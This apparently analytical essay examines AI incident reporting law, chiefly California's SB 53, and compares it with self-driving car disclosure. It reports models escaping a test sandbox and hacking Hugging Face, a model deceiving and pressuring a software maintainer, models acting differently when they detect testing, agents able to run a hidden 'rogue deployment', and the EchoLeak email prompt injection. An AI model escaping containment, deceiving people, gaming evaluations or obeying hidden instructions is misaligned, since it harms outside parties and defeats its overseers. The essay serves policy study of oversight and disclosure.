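In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The public first learned of the breach from Hugging Face, which announced it on July 16. OpenAI disclosed its own part days later.

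*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that California's officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the law's definitions, a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) counts only if it kills or injures somebody. Other harm counts only if it is catastrophic. By comparison, a robotaxi company must tell the federal government about a collision that does $1,001 of damage.

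SB 53 has one category of reportable incident that doesn't require harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The category excludes behavior during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED interprets that exclusion as covering OpenAI's test. That interpretation is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not whether its models would deceive the company. But the state could also have decided that the models hadn't deceived OpenAI, or that the risk was not catastrophic.

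California's legislators had considered a broader law, but an amendment limited some types of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the same official analysis that records the lower fine. Europe's code is broader here, giving developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. It might have covered the Hugging Face attack. However, the act's duties depend partly on whether a model is on the European market, and one of the models had not been released.

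In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. If they resembled the Hugging Face attack, SB 53 did not require reports of them either. In July, KQED found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier labs that had publicly disclosed containment failures. As with Baidu's crashes, outsiders can't tell whether Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had no failures or had some and did not disclose them.

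### What California keeps confidential

The public may learn little even from an incident that qualifies for reporting. Labs file reports through a confidential portal (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*), and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Cal OES, the state's Office of Emergency Services, must start publishing a yearly summary in 2027, without company names. Until then, nobody outside government has an official count of the reports filed.

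The summary may be vague because so few companies train models this large that a detailed description of an incident could identify the lab without naming it. The office must also leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity. Another lab might learn that a model had escaped a test environment without learning how to check its own models for the same problem.

The law requires a lab that redacts part of a published framework or model report to describe what kind of information it removed and why. That is better for readers than the federal crash order, which let Tesla withhold its entire narrative from the public. But the law is worse for officials. NHTSA always received Tesla's full text, whereas a lab must keep its unredacted text for five years but does not have to send it to the state, so an official who doubts a redaction must first demand the document.

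Labs disclose least about models they use only internally. SB 53 requires a public report when a lab deploys a model, which means making it available for others to use. Letting outsiders test the model doesn't count. A lab could therefore use a powerful model to write its code for months without publishing anything about it. The lab must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, but these summaries are confidential too. This is a serious gap in what the public can learn, because one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was more capable than anything OpenAI had released at the time.

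Employees could fill some of the gap. SB 53 forbids labs from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. But the new protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who notices a danger while training a model may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not reports of dangers that are legal. SB 53 does not protect employees in either group who talk to a journalist.

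### Accusations and lawsuits in the first year

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has several times accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, first in February 2026. OpenAI had rated its model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity capability, and the Midas Project believed this rating should have triggered extra safeguards under the company's own framework. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods (Fortune, 2026).

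SB 53 penalizes a lab for violating its own safety framework, so a lab that writes a vague one is harder to catch in a violation. California's disengagement reports had a similar weakness when robotaxi companies set their own thresholds for what to report.

The second dispute is about missing risk tiers. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier in four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Europe's code lists the same four risks, so OpenAI probably wrote the document for both laws. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for OpenAI's next three major releases, ending with GPT-6 Astra in September, contained no tiers. OpenAI had assessed the models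 under a different framework, which did not cover loss of control.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied, but The Midas Project has a fairly strong argument that it did not. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have departed from its framework. If it did, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the results. A court might read the framework less strictly, and the attorney general has not publicly taken a side. Still, outsiders could notice the omission only because the law had required OpenAI to publish its promises.

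California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in November, calling it a public nuisance and accusing it of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

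The suit also alleges that OpenAI withheld information from investigators. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that the company answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and did not reveal "the full universe of incidents". No court has ruled on these allegations, and Johnson's account mentions no claim under SB 53, the state's main AI disclosure law. If the allegations are true, that law gave the state's attorney general very little information about the year's best-known AI incident, and his subpoenas had not yet produced much more.

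### System cards and transparency scores

Labs published system cards for years before any law required them, so they could choose when to publish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a model card in August. Outsiders could use each model before they could read about its risks. For the models it covers, SB 53 now requires developers to publish a report no later than release.

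The law does less to ensure that a system card is informative. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by a Stanford-led team, measures company transparency more broadly. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses where its training data came from, how much computing power it used and how it tests for risks. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024.

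| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| Meta | 31 |
| xAI | 14 |

The average fell partly because the team changed the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, though IBM does not compete to build the most capable models and may have fewer secrets that rivals want. The index gives no more weight to disclosing a dangerous capability than to disclosing many less urgent facts, so a high score doesn't mean that a lab is candid about its worst risks. The team published the index in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it is a useful baseline for judging whether the law changes what companies disclose.

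The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates nine AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers, according to KQED. SB 53 allows this but requires large labs to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that the labs are writing the standards by which others judge them. That is true in California, but the duty to publish changes at least lets readers see when a lab weakens its standards.

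Outside evaluators sometimes reveal what a lab's own documents leave unclear. Johnson reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was among those who told Congress that many frontier labs rely mainly on written instructions to the models or on other AI systems that monitor them during tests. But evaluators usually depend on the lab for access.

### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has more independence than most evaluators. In July 2026 it was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

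Both organizations published detailed accounts in October, about three months after the test. The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

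This is much more than the public usually learns from a crash report. Nobody can repeat a robotaxi crash with the same car, street and pedestrian, but researchers can run a model through the same scenario many times, change one detail and measure how often it misbehaves. Some of the newer models' improvement may have come from recognizing that they were being tested, since their outputs also described the scenario as a test more often.

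The case also differs from Cruise's because the lab did not control all the evidence. The institute ran the test and had its own records, so Anthropic would have had trouble leaving out the worst part. But the institute had chosen to leave internet access on, so it was partly reporting on itself, and readers are better off with both accounts than with either alone.

SB 53 probably did not require any of this, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived a stranger rather than its developer. Anthropic and the institute deserve credit for publishing, but their example is weak evidence of what a lab would do if it alone knew about an incident.

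### Proposals for stronger duties

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links this change in position to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI wanted the law to cover the monitoring of models during training and testing, according to *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026). This would cover the stage at which OpenAI's own models escaped.

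Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered state agencies to draft new safety plans, reviving parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations came out on November 18. Under them, the state would set minimum standards instead of leaving each lab to write its own, and would require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Labs would have to report more kinds of incidents. The state could also order a lab to shut down a model in an emergency, and could limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

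California has started to prepare for outside testing. Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Both laws would be of little use if labs could refuse to be audited, so their value largely depends on whether the legislature adopts the recommendation to make testing compulsory.

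Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal version that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Labs would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside a lab could see its unreleased models, the area where public reports are weakest.

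David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" in Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competition. Amodei does have an interest in rules that Anthropic can easily afford to follow but a smaller rival cannot. The objection is strongest against the power to block training, which could stop a newcomer from catching up. It is weaker against placing evaluators inside companies, at least if the law applies only to the few that train the largest models.

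Evaluators working inside a lab would need its cooperation every day, and might come to share its view of which risks matter. They would also learn a lot that the public would not, unless the law let them publish their findings.

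## Which lessons carry over to duties on AI labs

Some lessons about disclosure from self-driving cars should apply to any AI system, but others depend on advantages that AI labs' products mostly lack, such as an agreed unit of use and a human baseline to compare against.

### Rates need exposure

The lesson that carries over most clearly is that a count of incidents means little without a measure of use. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that federal reports of self-driving incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. Someone who saw only the counts might have thought the cars had become nearly twice as dangerous.

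The size of the fall is uncertain. The researchers estimated the 2025 mileage from Waymo's announcements and Waymo's share of the industry, which they put midway between 49 and 68 percent. Across that range, the 2025 rate would be between about 4.4 and 7.5, which is still a fall. But they did not adjust for NHTSA's decision in June 2025 to stop collecting reports of many minor crashes, which must explain part of the fall.

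For AI in general, it is hard to establish even whether incidents are rising or falling relative to use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI systems, concludes that use is growing substantially faster than incidents. But its incident index combines actual harms, misuse that companies blocked and allegations in lawsuits, so a company that blocks more misuse would push the index up.

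### The public health study

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats AI incidents as epidemiologists treat cases of a disease. Doctors report cases late and unevenly, and may report more when a disease is in the news, but health officials still have to decide whether an outbreak is growing. The method corrects for reporting delays, divides incidents by exposure and adjusts for media attention. It then assigns each month to one of six phases, ranging from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated".

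Self-driving cars provided a test because companies had to file collision reports in California. The researchers compared those filings with 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers build mainly from news stories. The incidents ran from July 2014 to February 2025 and were covered in 565 reports. The researchers calculated rates per autonomous mile, using the mileage reported to the state.

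The news-based record and the state's record barely matched. When the researchers used each record separately to sort the months into phases, the results agreed for 15.3 percent of months, compared with about 9.7 percent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.062. Allowing for delays in news coverage made little difference. Reporters follow self-driving cars closely, so news-based records are probably no better for most other uses of AI, where they are often the only public records.

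Incidents per million miles fell between December 2020 and November 2024, the only period with mileage data, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). Without a real trend, chance would produce one at least that steep about a quarter of the time. The mileage figures may also be too low, because California's annual reports covered testing and probably missed much of the commercial service. If so, the true rate fell faster than the study's figures suggest.

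Abraham and colleagues concluded that a statistical model could not determine the phase alone and that experts should make the judgment with its help. To demonstrate this, they used news reports to pick out Waymo's first California incident in 2016 and Cruise's expansion in 2022 and withdrawal in 2023 as turning points. This is a weak test because they already knew the industry's history and had seen the state's data, and a better test would use experts who knew neither.

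The study's other case, deepfakes, had no real denominator. The team found 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, but nobody knows how many deepfakes people made in that time. As a proxy, the team used the number of "stars", a kind of bookmark, that programmers gave eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars measure interest in a tool, not how often people use it or how many people see the results. The researchers could tell that reported incidents rose relative to this proxy in 2022 and stayed high, but they couldn't tell how likely a deepfake was to hurt anyone.

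Mengesha and colleagues had the same difficulty and declined to classify two of their cases. One was AI-assisted attacks on large financial companies, where nobody counts the failed attempts. The other was wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition, where there are only a few known cases a year and nobody systematically records how often state and local police run searches.

Americans had an estimated 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The number of bad responses rose by two-thirds, while their share fell from about 60 percent to a third. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

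Almost all of this estimate depends on figures OpenAI chose to publish about its own users and models, which the researchers applied to every company. OpenAI tested its models on deliberately difficult conversations, so the estimated number of bad responses is probably too high. The downward trend is more believable, at least for OpenAI. Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026, so outsiders knew about as much about Gemini's rate of bad responses as they did about Tesla's crash rate when they had to guess its mileage.

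### A worked incident report

AI agents are models that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers and file systems. Incident reports for these agents could include exposure from the start. The report below is invented.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Event | A customer asked an agent to delete old test files. It also deleted live order records. The same thing happened to five other customers. |
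| System | Model version 4.2, with permission to delete files without asking |
| Severity | Six businesses could not take orders for up to 11 hours; no injuries; all records restored |
| Exposure | 310,000 deletion tasks by this version before the fix |
| Detection route | A customer complained after 14 hours; the lab's automatic monitor raised no alarm |
| Fix | The agent asks before deleting anything outside the folder named in the request; no repeats in the next 500,000 deletion tasks |
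| Evidence kept | Prompts, commands, the agent's written reasoning and the monitor's records |

An outsider could use this report to check the fix. Six failures in 310,000 tasks is about 19 per million. At that rate, the next 500,000 tasks would have produced about ten more, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in 10,000. The fix probably worked, unless customers had stopped asking for the kind of deletion that caused the failures.

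The report also says that six customers suffered the same failure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has settled whether a repeated failure should count as one incident or many. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records a campaign of attacks once, however many victims it has. That's sensible for a catalog of different failures, but a rate calculated from such records would miss repeats.

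Suppose the lab also publishes quarterly totals, again invented, with each affected customer counted separately.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2 million | 10 million |
| Agent-hours | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| Incidents | 40 | 90 |
| Of these, reported by customers | 30 | 36 |
| Of these, found by the lab's monitor | 10 | 54 |
| Incidents per million tasks | 20 | 9 |
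| Incidents per million agent-hours | 40 | 60 |

Incidents more than doubled from the first quarter to the second, but the rate per task fell by 55 percent. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95 percent intervals for the rate don't overlap. They are about 14 to 27 for the first quarter and 7 to 11 for the second.

The rate per agent-hour, however, rose by half. The average task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 9 because customers had begun giving the agent small chores. A lab could honestly publish either rate, and would presumably prefer the per-task rate, which fell. The law should therefore require labs to report both total tasks and total agent-hours, broken down by type of task.

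The hourly rate may have risen because the lab improved its monitor, which found five times as many incidents in the second quarter. Customer reports fell from 30 to 24 per million agent-hours, but that doesn't prove the agents became safer, because a better monitor may catch incidents before customers notice them. Still, if reports didn't include the detection route, a lab that looked harder for problems would appear to have become less safe.

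Customer reports would remain necessary even with good monitors. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

Even an accurate error rate for AI agents would lack a human benchmark. Police records show how often human drivers crash, but nobody keeps a national count of how often office workers delete the wrong files. Labs could compare an agent with its earlier versions, or pay people to do a sample of the same tasks. The sample would be large enough to measure common mistakes, but not rare, serious ones.

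### Narratives and raw evidence

Incident narratives should matter at least as much for AI agents as for cars. Tesla's released narratives showed that remote operators had caused two crashes that readers might have blamed on software. In an AI incident, the agent may have acted by itself, an attacker may have hijacked it, or a person may have followed its bad advice. *The Agent Incident Registry* records these as separate categories and has another for failures that appeared only in a test. Each category needs different repairs, so a combined total would be of little use to an engineer.

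But a short narrative may not be enough to find the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) examines EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that meant hidden instructions in an email could make it reveal confidential data. The public notices explained this, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had complied even though its reasoning identified the text as malicious. Investigators would need the model's inputs and reasoning to find out.

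Ezell and colleagues propose that the incident report include the model version, the tools and a redacted log. The developer would keep the full log and a record of recent changes to the system for investigators. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds the agent's stored memory and its messages to other agents, because an agent's earlier activity can affect what it does later.

The Cruise case is the best evidence that regulators need such material, not just the company's summary. The problem could be worse with AI because a lab may hold all the evidence. A robotaxi crash can leave witnesses, damage and police reports, but an AI agent's mistake inside a company's computers may leave only logs. Rerunning the model, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Claude Mythos 5, can make up for some of the missing evidence.

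The logs also have to be kept until someone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to keep nothing. Those limits protect privacy, but a victim who discovers the harm after three months may find that the logs have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for riskier work, such as agents that make purchases or financial decisions.

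Investigators should not rely too heavily on a model's written reasoning, since it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. They also need the commands the model issued and the results of those commands.

### Near misses and the review of nine industries

The federal crash order did not cover Waymo's school bus violations because the cars hit nobody, and California's AI law has a similar gap. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which reviews incident reporting in nine fields, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, gives reasons to close it. In one hospital study it cites, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm, so a system that collected only the major cases would have missed nearly all the incidents staff reported.

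Wei and Heim found that one system rarely serves both learning and punishment well, so an industry may need one channel for voluntary reports and another for violations. Even a confidential channel can fail, though. Aviation's confidential reporting system has received more than 2 million reports, but when the railroad regulator copied it, only 23 of about 800 US railroads took part, and some of those later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. AI labs compete over the technology itself more directly than airlines do, so a voluntary system for them could easily fail as the railroads' did.

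The review also cites some evidence that mandatory reports reduce harm. A 2023 study found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10 percent on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by 13 percent. Complaints are an imperfect measure of theft, but this is more direct evidence on the effect of a reporting duty than anything from robotaxis.

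Carmakers exploited vague rules too. When NHTSA's requirements for handing over defect documents were unclear, they denied that their cars had defects or that the defects affected safety, and one later recalled its cars for the problem it had denied. A lab could similarly argue that a model's escape did not meet a vague definition of "loss of control". A list of specific events, such as an agent gaining access to a system without its user's authorization, would leave less room for argument.

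Wei and Heim chose industries that already had robust reporting systems, nearly all in the United States. Their review can therefore help with designing a reporting system, but it can't show that reporting made those industries safe. They also did not compare the costs of reporting with its benefits.

### Checks at other labs

There is a plausible case for requiring checks at other car companies when one company has a failure, but nobody has proved that such checks would reduce crashes. Hard braking is an example of a shared fault. It occurred in many manufacturers' cars, according to *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an IEEE Spectrum essay by a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA.

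Such checks might be easier for AI labs. A robotaxi company has to recreate a street scene for its own sensors and software, but if a malicious email fools one lab's agent, every other lab could try the same email on its own agent that day. Labs also give their agents similar tools, so one agent's failure is a reasonable warning that others could fail too.

But a lab could train its model to refuse that email and pass the check without fixing the underlying problem. A regulator would need several variations, some kept secret. It should also save compulsory checks for serious failures, or labs would spend much of their time on tests that find nothing.

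### Where cars are a poor guide

Surveys and company data would be better sources than incident reports for harm that is diffuse and delayed. A car crash happens at a particular time and place, but if thousands of people gradually come to rely on a chatbot's bad medical advice, there may be no moment at which anybody would file a report. Mengesha and colleagues list five steps before such harm reaches a public database: someone has to notice it, recognize that AI was involved, record it and tell somebody, and then the database has to pick it up. If each step succeeded half the time (an invented figure), the database would contain about 3 percent of cases.

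**Catastrophes without a record.** Nobody can calculate the rate of an event that has never happened. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a safety target that keeps the yearly chance of an AI system killing 1,000 or more people below one in 10 million. Showing this from experience would take about 30 million years without such an event, by the rule used earlier for Tesla's crash-free miles.

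Buhl and colleagues propose that developers instead write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. For a weak model, the lab might show through testing that the model can't do the dangerous task at all. Critics reply that safety cases can give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues accept that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work. But a reviewer can check a written argument even if it is flawed, whereas an empty incident record gives them nothing to check.

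Uber tested its cars on public roads, where outsiders could witness a failure, but people outside a lab usually can't see the failures of a model it uses only internally. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models. The companies also shared the models' unedited reasoning and private information about how they monitored the models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

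In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concludes that the labs' own agents could plausibly have set up a very limited "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working without any human knowing, and that they may have had a motive to do so. No incident report would have contained this finding, because it concerned what the agents could do rather than anything they had done. Given the finding, these labs can no longer rule out a rogue deployment just by arguing that their models are too weak.

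A report that a robotaxi hit a chain doesn't help anyone cause similar crashes, but an exact account of how someone tricked an AI agent into stealing data could help others do the same. Wei and Heim therefore distinguish security incidents, in which outsiders attack an AI system, from safety incidents, in which the system harms others. Publishing details is riskier for security incidents, so labs will often be right to withhold them for a time. But labs could also cite security to hide embarrassing failures.

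AI models may behave well in a test because they recognize it as a test, and the UK institute's replays suggested that this is a real concern. Regulators have had little reason to worry about this with self-driving cars, although a car's software may fit a test route too closely. If models behave differently in tests, good results are weaker evidence of how they will behave for customers, and reports from ordinary use become more valuable.

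### Three designs for reporting

#### Full publication

Under the most open design, labs would publish every incident report in full as soon as they filed it. The greatest advantage is that nobody would have to trust the regulator's judgment. Independent researchers calculated Waymo's crash rate because its mileage and crash reports were public, and outsiders corrected their view of Tesla's robotaxis once they could read the crash narratives. Rival labs would also get each warning immediately.

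Requiring each lab to publish detailed reports of its near misses would discourage labs from looking for problems. People used California's disengagement reports to rank companies, and the rankings penalized companies whose test drivers were cautious. Labs that searched hard for near misses could expect similar headlines. Reports that described a working method of attack would also give attackers instructions, and we can't tell from Tesla's accounts of minor bumps what would happen then.

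#### Confidential reporting to a regulator

Labs could instead send everything to a regulator that keeps it secret. They would have less reason to leave out embarrassing details, and the regulator could see logs and unreleased models that would be unsafe to publish. Self-driving cars offer some support for this. Zoox's exemption required it to report privately to NHTSA, so it told the agency about a robotaxi that had driven into a fire scene, and it recalled its software within a month.

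If AI labs reported to a regulator in confidence, the public couldn't tell whether the regulator was vigilant or idle. NHTSA could read Tesla's full crash narratives for months while outsiders argued over what had caused the crashes. Confidentiality also didn't make Cruise candid. The regulator would need staff who can understand the reports, and a former NHTSA adviser complained in IEEE Spectrum that US transport departments had too few of them.

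#### A tiered mix

The remaining option is to give different audiences different parts of each report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version of this. Several of its authors worked at Google DeepMind. Governments would receive information about how labs train and use their models. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive reports on incidents, near misses, dangerous abilities and safeguards.

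Experience with cars suggests two changes to the proposal by Kolt and colleagues. The first is to publish usage statistics, which they would give only to governments, because the public needs them to calculate incident rates. The second is to send serious warnings to every lab. Kolt and colleagues would share safety information only with developers that contribute their own. That encourages labs to join, but a lab that refused would miss warnings about hazards to its own customers. The table applies a tiered design with these changes to the invented agent report.

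| Information | Public | Other labs and approved experts | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents, tasks and agent-hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narrative, severity, detection route and fix | Yes, without details that enable an attack | In full | In full |
| A test that reproduces the failure | After the fix, if safe | As soon as it is ready | As soon as it is ready |
| Full logs and details of unreleased models | No | No | Yes |

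The argument for this design is that each audience can get most of what it needs without the information that makes disclosure dangerous. A customer can judge an agent's record without seeing its logs, and an engineer at another lab can test for a failure without knowing how the first lab trained its model.

The weak point of tiered disclosure is the boundary between tiers. The federal crash order is a tiered system, and Tesla used it to withhold every robotaxi crash narrative until May 2026. A lab could likewise withhold every awkward detail by calling it a security risk.

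To prevent this, the law could forbid labs from withholding a whole narrative and make them justify each deletion to the regulator. Deletions could expire after a fixed period, such as 90 days, unless the regulator renewed them. This would suit a flaw that a lab can repair, but a method of getting a model to help make a biological weapon might stay dangerous for years, so approved experts would have to check such cases on the public's behalf.

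Any of the three designs would need information from sources other than the labs. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend combining mandatory company reports with voluntary ones, a channel for reports from the public, and an independent agency to investigate serious cases. Austin's school district showed the value of public reports when it documented Waymo's violations with its own bus cameras. But ordinary users of AI agents seldom have comparable evidence, and may know only that an agent gave a wrong answer or lost a file. Labs could help by giving users a downloadable record of what the agent did to attach to a complaint.
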